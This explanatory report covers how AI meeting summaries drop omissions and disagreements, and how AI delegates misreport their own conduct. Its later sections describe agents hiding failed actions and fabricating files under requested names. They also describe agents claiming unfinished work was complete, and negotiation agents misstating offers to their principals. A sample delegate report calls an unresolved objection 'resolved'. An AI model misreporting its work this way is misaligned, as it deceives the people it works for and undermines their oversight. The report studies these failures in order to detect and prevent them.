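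A system can also suggest possible omissions and leave the decision to a person. *OmitEHR* (2026) does this for AI-written hospital summaries. Two doctors each reviewed its ten most likely omissions for each of 25 patients, and both confirmed at least one for 24 of the patients. When a language-model judge made the suggestions, they did so for only 12. But both doctors confirmed only 71 of OmitEHR's 250 suggestions, or 28%. At that rate, the manager would find about three real omissions in every ten suggestions, which might be worth five minutes after an important call.

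People aren't reliable judges either. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Unlike the automatic judges, the doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements.

These results cast some doubt on FRAME's improvement in omission, because a language model also produced that score. The same judge scored both FRAME and the GPT-4o baseline, so the comparison is still informative, but the judge could have missed omissions in both.

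### A summary for one reader

Most meeting software writes a single summary for everyone, and most tests assume there is one correct list of important points. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting minutes, makes this assumption explicit by instructing annotators to treat the human-written minutes as the authority on what was worth recording. A true statement missing from those minutes counts as unimportant. If the person taking minutes of the supplier call left out the liability exchange because it seemed trivial, an AI summary would lose marks for including it.

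Different readers need different things from the same meeting. The summary's weighted coverage was 57% for the manager because it left out the concession, which matters most to her. A colleague who runs the warehouse might give the delivery date a weight of 5 and everything else, including the concession, a weight of 1. If the delivery date is among the eight points in the summary, its weighted coverage for him is 12/14, or 86%.

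SCOPE, an addition to FRAME by Kirstein and colleagues, tries to account for the reader. Before selecting facts, the model answers nine questions about the person who will read the summary. They cover four subjects:

- the reader's background and expertise
- their interests and gaps in knowledge
- what they can act on or are responsible for
- how much explanation they need

The model then uses its answers to decide which facts to keep. A model that is only told to write for a purchasing manager has to work this out while writing the summary.

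To test the result, the researchers created P-MESA, which uses a language model to grade a summary on seven qualities: factuality, completeness, relevance, fit with the reader's goals, order of priority, fit with the reader's knowledge, and how well it puts information in context. The model's judgments of whether a summary had a given problem matched people's well, with a balanced accuracy of about 89% or more, but the published figures for this comparison don't include completeness.

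SCOPE also had the best median rank when five human annotators compared three ways of tailoring 20 summaries to a described reader. It did better than role-playing, in which the model acts as the reader, on factuality and fit with the reader's knowledge, but no better on completeness. The annotators were judging on behalf of someone else, so the test doesn't show whether a real absent person would have learned what they needed.

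Tailoring may also make summaries less accurate. On the real meetings, FRAME's median scores for fabrication and omission were both 1 when it wrote for a general reader and 2 when it used SCOPE. The researchers consider the general and tailored scores close, and a one-point difference in a small sample may not mean much. But selecting facts for one person adds a step where the system can discard something important.

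The purchasing manager's summary would depend heavily on the quality of her reader profile. SCOPE can infer a profile from what someone says in the meeting, but she wasn't there, so she would have to supply one. She could start with her mandate, but it doesn't mention liability. If the system treated the mandate as a complete description of her interests, it could filter out the liability concession because she hadn't anticipated it. She could prevent this by telling the system to include every commitment the delegate makes and to list first any that fall outside the mandate.

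## Why disagreement drops out of summaries

If the manager told her software to list every commitment, her summary would probably include the delegate's concession but could still omit the objection that led to it, because objections, hesitations and half-made offers don't commit anyone to anything. In this report, contested moments are points at which people disagree, object, hesitate or bargain over a concession. They are unusually easy to leave out of a summary.

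### Why an objection is easy to miss

Suppose the objection at minute 31 comes from Marta Lind, the supplier's sales director. She asks who pays if a port closes, and the delegate points to clause 14, which makes the supplier pay. She mentions that her insurers read contracts closely, then says, "We'd struggle with clause 14 as it stands." The delegate replies, "We can probably live with that."

Lind's remarks take up perhaps 40 words of a 6,500-word call. If the two sides spent ten minutes on price, a model that ranks topics by how long people talked about them will put price far above her concern. She also never uses words like "object" or "refuse". A reader has to connect the port, the insurers and the clause to see that she doesn't want to pay for late deliveries. A model that took each remark separately would find a question, a comment about insurers and a mild complaint.

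The layout of meeting notes makes this worse. Lind's objection has no obvious place under headings such as "Decisions" and "Next steps", because nobody decided anything about it or agreed to do anything. Even FRAME, Kirstein and colleagues' staged system, has no label for objections, so hers would have to count as an insight or as context and might score too low to be included.

Lind may also be the only person on the call who objects. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models represent minority views in public opinion, not in meetings. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view was in the minority. Every model represented those who said yes less well than it represented everyone else.

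Closer evidence comes from real business calls. For *Spot the BlindSpots*, three employees of Observe.AI, which sells software to call centers, had 20 models summarize 2,500 customer calls (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025). For each of 13 features, such as sentiment, they measured what share of the varieties present in a call also appeared in its summary. If a customer sounded angry, neutral and pleased at different points and the summary reflected only two of these, the summary would score 67% for sentiment.

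The summaries averaged 92.5% on urgency and 82.6% on sentiment, but only 68.6% on hesitations and false starts and 61.6% on repetition. Someone who is unhappy with a clause may well hesitate or make the same point twice, so a summary that leaves these out may hide the objection. Yet a language model rated the summaries' overall quality at 4.64 out of 5 on average, so an ordinary quality score would not have revealed the problem.

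### Four ways to lose a disagreement

A summary can leave out an objection, leave out who raised it, soften it, or report an open question as settled. Each of these gives the manager a different false impression.

| What the summary loses | How it might describe minute 31 | What the manager would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The objection | "The parties discussed price and delivery" | Liability came up at all |
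| Its author | "Concerns about clause 14 were noted" | The supplier objected, not her own delegate |
| Its strength | "The supplier had a question about clause 14" | The supplier may refuse to sign |
| Its open status | "The parties agreed on clause 14" | She still has something to decide |

A summary that omits who objected to clause 14, or how strongly, still mentions the objection, which might prompt the principal to open the transcript. "The parties agreed on clause 14" is more dangerous because it gives her a reason not to look. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues describe the same risk in customer service, where a summary may present a partial fix as a full solution.

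Softening is the hardest of these errors to prove. Lind asked a question about the clause, so a checker comparing the summary with the transcript would find support for the sentence. A summarizer can soften a disagreement without wanting to mislead the manager, although a delegate that reports on itself may have a motive to hide its own concession.

Common automatic measures are poor at detecting when a summary leaves out a speaker or credits an opinion to the wrong one. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, demonstrate this with an imaginary debate about office spending. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would waste money, and Ringo would rather have pastries. They scored summaries of the debate with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions got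 0.72 and one that left out Ringo got 0.71, while a correct summary in different words got only 0.62.

### Who gets lost in a parliamentary debate

To find out whether a reader could learn each person's view, Cunningham and colleagues developed a different test:

1. A language model summarizes a debate.
2. Another model reads only the summary and reconstructs what a particular speaker said, including the issues they raised, their position, their arguments and their proposals.
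3. BERTScore compares the reconstruction with the original speech.
4. The test repeats this for every speaker.

If the summary leaves someone out or credits their view to someone else, the second model can't reconstruct that person's view correctly. In the doughnut debate, this lowered the score of the summary with swapped opinions from 0.72 to 0.50 and the score of the summary that omitted Ringo from 0.71 to 0.51. The paraphrase now scored higher than both, at 0.56. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers, and 96% of their verdicts were favorable.

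The researchers applied the test to 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates in 2005 and 2006. They chose old debates because they needed official translations of the transcripts to compare languages, and the Parliament later stopped publishing them. Five models wrote 2,000 summaries between them, using four methods and both the original and the translated transcripts.

The table shows the scores that their published regression predicts for people who spoke at the start, middle and end of a debate. "One step" means the model summarized the whole debate at once, and "staged" is the most elaborate method they tried. The scores measure similarity, so 0.17 doesn't mean that 17% of a speech made it into the summary.

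| Model | One step: start | One step: middle | One step: end | Staged: start | Staged: middle | Staged: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

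When Claude Sonnet 4 summarized a debate in one step, speakers in the middle scored less than half as much as those who opened it. The predicted score was lowest about two-thirds of the way through, which would be minute 30 of the supplier call. GPT-5's scores were much more even. The two small open-weight models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, did best with the final speakers and often left out the middle ones entirely.

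Adding an instruction to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the bias in any of the models. It also made GPT-5's summaries worse overall, lowering the predicted score for an opening speaker from 0.50 to 0.32. Mentioning every speaker may leave less room to explain what each one thought, though the study doesn't establish that this caused the drop.

Summarizing each speech separately was not enough on its own either. In the simpler version of this method, the model wrote a short structured note on each speech and then wrote a summary from the notes. Phi-4's score for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, but its score for the middle speaker stayed at 0.08. Results for the larger models were mixed.

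The staged method in the table added another step. After writing a note on each speech, the model wrote separate summaries of everyone's positions, the issues, the arguments and the proposals, then merged the four. This raised the middle speaker's score for all five models. The gain was modest, though. Opening speakers scored somewhat lower in the GPT-5 and Claude summaries, and middle speakers in Sonnet's summaries still scored only 0.26.

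Language mattered too, though less than speaking order. The Claude models represented speeches in languages other than English less accurately, and staging mostly didn't fix this. They were still less accurate when they worked from the Parliament's English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations may have lost information, partly because translators often worked through a third language. The study's similarity measure is also less reliable for languages with little text online. The manager should be wary if her supplier's team switches to Greek or Finnish during the call. The study didn't test people who speak English with an accent.

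Finally, summaries by the Claude models included more of what left-of-center parties had said. Phi-4's summaries showed the same bias once staging had improved their coverage of the middle speakers. The summaries left out more of what the other parties said, but did not attribute more false statements to them. Nobody has shown that models favor buyers over suppliers like this, but the result illustrates how a summary can omit more of one side's case without containing a false sentence.

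Disagreement could be easier or harder to preserve in a summary of a supplier call than in a summary of a parliamentary debate. The debates had about 25 speeches each, so far more people competed for space in the summary than would on a call of four or five. But a member of parliament usually states a position in a prepared speech, whereas Lind hints at hers in three remarks with someone else talking in between. Her position would be much harder to extract with a program that writes one note per speech.

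### Does the middle of a meeting disappear?

Tests on actual meetings give less reason to worry about the middle. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) measured whether summaries by ten small open-weight models neglected one end of a conversation more than the other. It used 773 English meetings, including academic discussions and public meetings in US cities, along with shorter conversations. The average imbalance was between 1.34 and 1.62 in short conversations but below 0.1 in texts as long as a typical meeting. For comparison, a summary that only copied material from the first 15% of a medium-length transcript scored 0.35.

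Sun and colleagues warn that the low figure may not mean that the models covered long meetings evenly. The models may have covered the whole meeting too thinly for any preference to appear. The measure also compares only the beginning with the end, so a summary that skipped the middle could still look balanced.

Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, argue that earlier research exaggerated the problem because it traced summaries back to their sources by matching pairs of words, which often fails when a summary rephrases the source. On one set of news articles, 50% of the source sentences that word matching picked out were correct, versus 78% for a method that compares the meanings of whole sentences. With the better method, they found that five older models drew more on the middle and later parts of a text than human summarizers did. They tested news, short chats and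 long documents, but no meetings.

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found similar evidence in customer calls, where summaries included something from 97.9% of the parts of a call, on average. However, Ramnath and colleagues found in *DIAL-SUMMER* that the turns missing from summaries came most often from the middle of short chats.

The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Rahimi and colleagues measured where a summary's content came from, while Cunningham and colleagues measured whether a reader could tell what each person thought. "The parties will revisit clause 14" draws on minute 31 of the supplier call, so it would count as using the middle of the call, but someone who read only that sentence couldn't tell what Lind thought.

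Timing alone probably wouldn't explain why her objection was missing from the summary of a 45-minute call. If she had made the same three remarks at minute 2, they would still have been short and indirect and led to no decision.

### Working out positions before writing

A model that writes a summary in one step has to settle how to present a disagreement while it is also trying to produce smooth prose. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separate these tasks. They tested their method in January 2026 on reviews of 914 films, with an average of 94 reviews per film:

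1. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked seven aspects of the film, such as the plot, the performances and the pacing.
2. A mathematical procedure, with no language model involved, finds the overall set of verdicts that disagrees least with the critics' individual verdicts.
3. A language model turns each overall verdict into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

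The second step is called belief merging. If K₁ to Kₙ are the critics' sets of verdicts and ω is a possible overall set, the distance d(ω, K) counts the aspects on which the two differ. In its simplest form, the procedure picks the ω with the smallest total distance:

D(ω) = d(ω, K₁) + d(ω, K₂) + ... + d(ω, Kₙ)

Suppose six critics like the plot and four don't. The method chooses a favorable verdict because that contradicts four critics instead of six. If several sets of verdicts tie, it averages them.

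The researchers compared this with a prompt that gave a model all the reviews and asked for a summary reflecting the full range of opinions. GPT-4.1 then rated how well each summary preserved disagreements between critics, on a scale up to 10.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Belief merging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 6.36 | 6.71 |
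| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

Only the two Llama models improved a lot, partly because they sometimes failed at the task when they had to read all the reviews themselves. In one published example, both wrote about programming instead of the film. The Qwen models barely changed, and GPT-5 did worse with belief merging. Another form of prompting had the four open-weight models answer questions about the reviews before summarizing them. It did badly, with scores between 1.95 and 2.78.

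Belief merging would suit the supplier call poorly in any case, because it produces one verdict per topic. If three people seemed content with the liability clause and only Lind objected, the simple version of the formula would mark the clause as acceptable, and the model writing the summary would receive no sign that she disagreed. Even the merged summaries in the film example, which contrast good performances with a weak plot, don't show which critics disagreed about either.

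The manager would benefit more if the software recorded each person's position and didn't then merge them. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps positions separate. It assigns a "speaker" model to each document in a collection, and a "moderator" model generates tailored questions for the relevant speakers. Their answers go into an outline that records which document each position came from, before a model writes the summary. Within individual paragraphs, the summaries covered and balanced their sources 38% to 58% better than those of earlier systems. The researchers tested the method using GPT-4 on web pages about yes-or-no questions, such as whether law school is worth it, but not on speech.

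In the supplier call, each participant could take the place of a document. The outline's entry on liability would record that Lind objects to clause 14, that the delegate said it could "probably live with that", and that nobody confirmed an outcome. The manager could compare the outline with the final summary, as with FRAME's list of facts, to see whether the summary had softened anything.

### Telling the model to keep the conflict

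A simpler remedy is to ask for the disagreement directly. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) tried this in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, using accounts of a night attack in 1462 by Vlad the Impaler, the ruler of Wallachia, against the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. The Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles tell the story differently, and the paper gives the example of whether the attack was a victory or a failed assassination. The researchers had a language model extract the claims, pair up those that conflicted, and summarize them using four prompts. Another model instance scored the results from 0 to 1.

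A plain request for a summary scored 0.47 for neutrality and 0.60 for preserving the conflict, because the model often picked one side's version. A prompt that told the model to attribute each claim and not to resolve the dispute scored 1.00 on both. Asking for a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides did nearly as well (0.95 and 1.00), as did asking the model to write like an academic historian (0.97 and 1.00). The exact wording may therefore matter less than giving the model some reason not to pick a side. The test used only one historical event and an automatic judge, so the small differences between the three better prompts mean little.

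These prompts may have worked where the European Parliament instruction failed because the software had already found the conflicting claims and placed them side by side, so the writing model only had to keep them. A model that reads the whole supplier call would first have to recognize that "We'd struggle with clause 14 as it stands" is an objection.

Specific instructions seem more promising than a general appeal to fairness. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues wrote a prompt aimed at the features that call summaries tended to miss, average coverage rose by up to 5.87% across nine models. The manager could likewise ask for every objection, even an indirect one, and for who made it and whether anyone settled it.

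An instruction to preserve conflict can also create false balance, in which a report treats a weak claim as equal to a strong one. Creanga and colleagues distinguish disputes about interpretation from disputes about facts. If Lind complains that the buyer paid three invoices late and the accounts show only one late payment, the manager needs both the complaint and the figure from the accounts. "The parties have different views on invoices" would be neutral but much less useful. Balepur and colleagues avoid false balance by using only questions on which both sides have a reasonable case, but nobody can choose a supplier's arguments in advance.

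The model might also report a routine question as an objection. The night attack is no evidence of how often this happens, because the two accounts really did conflict. A false alarm would take the manager a minute to check against the transcript, which is much less harmful than missing a real objection, unless there are so many false alarms that she stops checking them.

Evron and Schneier (2025) warn in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* that participants can shape their speech to influence a summarizer, so a point's prominence in the summary doesn't prove that it mattered most in the meeting.

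### Minute 31, rewritten

For the supplier call, the software should quote the objection and the delegate's reply, "We can probably live with that," because paraphrasing the reply would mean deciding what the delegate meant. It should mark the point as settled only if someone confirmed an outcome aloud. If it guesses what the supplier now believes, it should word this as a guess.

An entry like this takes about 80 words, so the manager would have to accept a longer recap or less detail about delivery. Instead of "terms agreed", she would read:

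> Liability for late deliveries is still open (clause 14, minute 31). Marta Lind, the supplier's sales director, objected to paying for losses from late deliveries. She said, "We'd struggle with clause 14 as it stands." Your delegate replied, "We can probably live with that." Your instructions do not cover liability. Nobody said whether the clause would stay, change or go, and the conversation moved on to price. Lind may believe you agreed to drop it.

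## When the delegate reports on its own conduct

Software that took no part in the call could write an entry like that from the transcript. Many agents report on their own work instead, and the manager's delegate might message her as soon as it hangs up:

> Price and March delivery agreed. The supplier had a query about clause 14, which I resolved.

The delegate has information that the transcript lacks, such as whether it tried to send her a message that failed. But it also chooses how to describe its own concession, and here it has described an objection as a query and an open question as a success. If it misunderstood the supplier at minute 31, its report will probably repeat the misunderstanding, so the report is a poor check on its conduct.

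Self-reports also leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' plans and reports with records of their actions, and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Any short report has to leave a lot out. More worryingly, the reports drifted toward the original plan, especially when the agent had departed further from it. A delegate with this habit would report that a call followed the mandate, even if it had conceded something the mandate didn't cover.

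### Reporting success after a failure

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, borrow a term from research on organizations, where "upward" deception means misleading a superior. They define it by judging the same task twice, once from the agent's final report and once from the full record of its actions:

Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal)

Φ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Upward deception therefore occurs when the task looks like a success in the report but a failure in the record.

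The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. Each task contained an ordinary obstacle that an honest agent would have mentioned.

| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| It could not open the file | Answered without reporting this | 62.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | Answered without reporting this | 76.4% |
| It could not open the file, but a similar one was in the same folder | Used the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% |
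| It had no tool for downloading a document | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% |
| The document did not exist | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% |

In the last two kinds of task, agents also fabricated the document and saved it under the requested name in 22.3% and 45.0% of cases, respectively. These figures exclude cases where the agent gave any hint that the file was synthetic. GPT-5 always reported the missing document, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to deceive, but when a file was unreadable, it still answered without mentioning this 62.5% of the time.

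These models are now at least a year old, and every task put an obstacle in the agent's way, so the rates don't show how often agents mislead people in normal use. The definition is also too narrow for the supplier call. If the goal was to settle price and delivery, both the delegate's report and the record would show success, so the formula would not count the report as deceptive even though it hid a concession. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) also notes that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds.

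### What users have caught their agents doing

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what goes wrong outside the laboratory by collecting 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI. They read a sample and used a language model to look for kinds of failure they had missed, which gave them 23 categories in seven groups. Using a model, they then found 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 of the posts.

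| Group | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources (3 categories) | Runs on without making progress | 29.0% |
| Following instructions and plans (4) | Ignores an explicit instruction | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation (4) | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority (6) | Makes a consequential change without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms (4) | Sounds surer than the evidence allows | 6.8% |
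| Exposure of information (1) | Reveals customers' names | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimization (1) | Passes a check without doing the job | 1.9% |

The agent misdescribed its own actions in 679 cases, or 10.3% of the failures. One agent reported that it had updated all 15 files but had left one unchanged, which the user learned only later. The other kinds of misrepresentation concerned the state of the user's files and systems, the tools the agent had, and the sources it cited.

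The 10.3% is a share of the failures people posted about, so it doesn't mean that agents misreport one task in ten. It also leaves out every false report that nobody noticed. The model that sorted the posts was usually right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures human readers found.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, nearly half of them software engineers. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and together they mentioned just 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios illustrating five categories, and every category was familiar to at least one person from experience.

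Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability across the categories), and they rated misdescribed actions as both serious and hard to notice. People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than people who had only imagined it did, and were more willing to delegate again. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters. They were estimating how noticeable a failure would be, so the survey doesn't measure how many false reports people catch.

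Participants often responded to misrepresentation by checking the work themselves. One now reviews the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. The purchasing manager can't check her delegate's account as quickly, because she has to go back to the conversation.

### How often current models mislead

The newest models still write misleading reports, but the rates vary greatly from test to test. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put nine models under pressure in 477 simulated everyday tasks, such as returning purchases and sorting email. A language model compared what each agent told the user with what the agent had seen and done. It sorted misleading reports into falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment (leaving out an important fact the agent knew) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem).

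The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 1.7%. Of the 414 deceptive runs that the judge could classify, 83% mainly involved falsification and 17% concealment.

One of these cases closely resembles the supplier call. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to update a shared playlist with friends' suggestions. The model added songs but abandoned the removals partway through, marked the job complete and reported only the additions. Its report of the additions was true, so someone checking each sentence would have found no error. In another task, an agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but it couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own "return label", sent that and reported that it had sent the printable label. It scored higher for completing the task than an agent that admitted the problem.

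*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 tasks, each in a neutral version and a version with an inducement to deceive. The inducement raised the average deception rate from about 10% to 51% on tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, and from about 31% to 87% on long tasks. The long tasks are the most like a 45-minute call, because new facts keep arriving and the agent has to correct what it said earlier. A language model judged these reports too, and agreed with people on 97 of 100 samples.

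Agents also mislead when nobody pressures or obstructs them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of runs, the agents left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

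Two models took part in all three tests:

| Share of runs with a misleading report | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, under pressure | 0% | 15.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, tool use, neutral | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Xu and colleagues, tool use, with inducement | 36.0% | 36.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, long tasks, neutral | 58.3% | 1.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, long tasks, with inducement | 83.3% | 47.8% |
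| Smyth and colleagues, incomplete reviews only | 59.0% | 94.9% |

Claude Opus 5 looks perfectly honest in one row but misleads in most runs in another. The tests used different tasks, judges and definitions, so the manager couldn't rely on any single test to choose an honest delegate.

### Reports from a negotiation

Most of these tests involve files, code and apps. Two studies are closer to the supplier call, but both used typed negotiations with simulated principals and examined what agents told the principal during the bargaining rather than afterwards.

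In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over things like a used car while consulting a principal who couldn't see the negotiation. In 13.0% of runs, the agents misstated what had happened or left out an important alternative when reporting to the principal. The rate was 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 46.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run, an agent pushed its principal to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, which the seller had never said. Another agent told its principal that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

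Misreporting barely correlated with how good a deal the agent got (r = 0.03), so it doesn't look like a successful tactic. Much of the misconduct toward principals persisted when the principal replied only "I'll leave it to you", which is roughly what a busy manager would say.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models in negotiations over disputes and sales. The models sometimes asked the principal to approve an amount the other side hadn't offered. This happened in at most 7% of negotiations for 16 of the models and in 27% for the other. Some of these requests were for approval of a counteroffer, so not all of them were false reports.

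No one seems to have tested the reports that delegates write after spoken meetings. These reports could be worse because the delegate also has to deal with transcription errors and ambiguous remarks, or better because nobody is waiting for an answer and the delegate can reread the transcript before writing.

### Error, habit or deceit

The manager's delegate might report that it "resolved" clause 14 because it misunderstood the conversation, because its training favored reports that please the reader, or because it meant to mislead her. The wording would be the same in each case, but each cause needs a different remedy.

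Misunderstanding is the easiest explanation to test. If the delegate's software misheard "we can't drop clause 14" as "we can drop clause 14", the report will be wrong but will match the text the delegate received. The negotiating agents that took "ok" for consent would likewise have reported a deal in good faith. Honest mistakes should also sometimes make a delegate look worse than it was. *MCAIR* (2026) defines one such case, in which an agent finishes a job but doesn't claim to have finished it. If nearly all of a delegate's mistakes make it look better, misunderstanding is a poor explanation.

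Guo and colleagues suspect that training is often responsible. Models learn to give answers that look helpful and complete, while a failed action may produce only a brief error message, with no penalty for ignoring it. An agent with this habit can mislead people without planning to. The file reviews fit this explanation because the instructions were neutral and gave the agents no reason to hide a gap. The most direct test would be to change what training rewards and see whether the reports change.

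Deliberate deception also requires that the agent have the truth available and choose the false version for its effect on the reader. In some of Guo and colleagues' logs, the agent did have the truth available. One agent noted "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose of a drug. Simple ignorance can't explain this, but a strong habit of always supplying an answer could.

Written reasoning in which the delegate planned the concealment would be better evidence, and so would a report that changed depending on whether the delegate expected to be checked. Researchers could give a delegate the same finished call twice, telling it once that the manager would read the transcript and once that she wouldn't. A mishearing would appear in both reports. If the delegate mentioned the concession only when it expected her to read the transcript, error would be a poor explanation, although training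 that rewards agents for satisfying a checker might produce the same pattern.

A model's internal activity could eventually help identify false reports. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector that caught 56.8% of the runs containing false claims, with a threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns. But the detector used the activity of a different model as it processed the agents' transcripts. The result therefore shows that another model's activity can be used to identify these reports as false, but reveals little about what the original agents were doing when they wrote them.

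### Why silence should give a reporter away

Economists have shown that even a self-interested reporter may have to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, analyze a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who doesn't. The seller can stay silent but can't get away with a lie, because the buyer can verify any claim.

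Suppose the delegate's software scores every call 0, 10, 20 or 30 for how well the delegate kept to its mandate, with each score equally likely. The delegate can attach the score to its report or leave it out, but can't alter it. The delegate aims to make a good impression on the manager, who knows that the score exists.

1. If delegates never attached the score, she would assume the average, which is 15.
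2. A delegate that scored 20 or 30 would then do better by attaching it.
3. Only scores of 0 and 10 would remain hidden, so she would now assume 5.
4. A delegate that scored 10 would therefore attach it too, and a missing score would have to mean 0.

In general, a delegate with score x gains nothing by disclosing it only if

x ≤ the average score of all delegates that stay silent

If the silent delegates have different scores, at least one is above the group's average and has a reason to report. The best of them keep leaving the silent group until only the worst remain, so the manager can treat silence as an admission of a bad score.

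The argument depends on her knowing there is something to disclose. In the real supplier call, nobody told her that liability came up. Suppose that delegates concede something outside their mandate in 10% of calls and never report it. Reports on the other 90% don't mention a concession either, because there was none. If she treated silence as an admission, she would be wrong nine times out of ten, so a delegate that has conceded something can pass for one that hasn't. Ronald Dye made this point about companies in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985): if investors can't tell whether managers have any news, managers can hide bad news by keeping quiet.

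If the supplier emailed to thank her for being flexible on clause 14, she would know which fact the delegate had left out and could ask about it.

The argument also assumes that the reporter considers how its silence will look. A model that leaves things out from habit may not, and then the manager's suspicion, even if justified, wouldn't make it disclose more.

### Making omissions visible again

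The manager can restore part of the argument by requiring the delegate to answer the same questions after every call:

- Which commitments did you make, and which of them does the mandate not cover?
- Who objected, and did anyone settle the objection aloud?
- Which items in the mandate did you not raise?
- Which messages or other actions failed?

A blank answer now stands out, and she or her software can check an answer of "none", so the delegate can no longer hide the concession just by leaving it out.

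A model can fill in a form as carelessly as it writes a report. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, Rocchia (2026) gave 100 activity logs to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, a search had started but never returned its results. The model had to answer a question that depended on those results, then complete a form with a section for unresolved items. The missing results were mentioned in 29% of these forms, compared with 5% for a simpler form without that section, and 71% stated that nothing was open. In a second run, whenever the form mentioned the missing results, the answer did too, so the form revealed nothing that the answer had left out.

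When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any data was missing, it said yes for all 110 logs he tried. This suggests that the manager's software should ask specific questions separately, instead of adding an "anything unresolved" box to the end of a report. But Rocchia knew what kind of gap to ask about. The manager wouldn't think to ask about liability, so she would need a broader question, such as which topics outside its mandate the delegate discussed.

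The form also has to allow "I can't tell" as an answer. Guo and colleagues found that demanding answers in a strict format made agents more likely to hide a failure. Without the strict format, a DeepSeek model failed to report a problem in 47.5% of cases, down from 87.5%.

Pressing an agent for an explanation can backfire too. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents in a simulated staffing discussion had to balance honesty against confidentiality. When someone pressed them for the real reason behind a choice, they revealed private information at least about twice as often, and the share that made false claims rose from 13% to 30%. The manager has a stronger right to an answer than a colleague does, so her delegate might behave better. Still, she shouldn't treat a fluent explanation of "We can probably live with that" as evidence of what happened.

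Telling an agent to be honest helps somewhat. In Rocchia's test, adding "Be honest in your response" reduced the share of answers that ignored the missing results from 73% to 9%, but most answers still relied on the outdated results and only added a caveat. Guo and colleagues told agents not to guess and to report any problems, which cut the deception rates of three models by 33 to 48 percentage points but left them at 25% to 50%.

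It is safer for separate software to write the main account, because it has no mistakes of its own to explain. It should work from the transcript, the mandate and the action log without seeing the delegate's report first. The log matters because the delegate might have told the supplier "I've checked with her" when it had never sent her a message, and a summarizer with only the transcript could repeat that claim as fact.

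Separating the two roles doesn't guarantee a better account. A neutral summarizer can still leave out the concession, and one built on the same model may misread the conversation just as the delegate did. Adding agents isn't enough either. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to give helpers part of the file review, the agents covered more files, but a large majority of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

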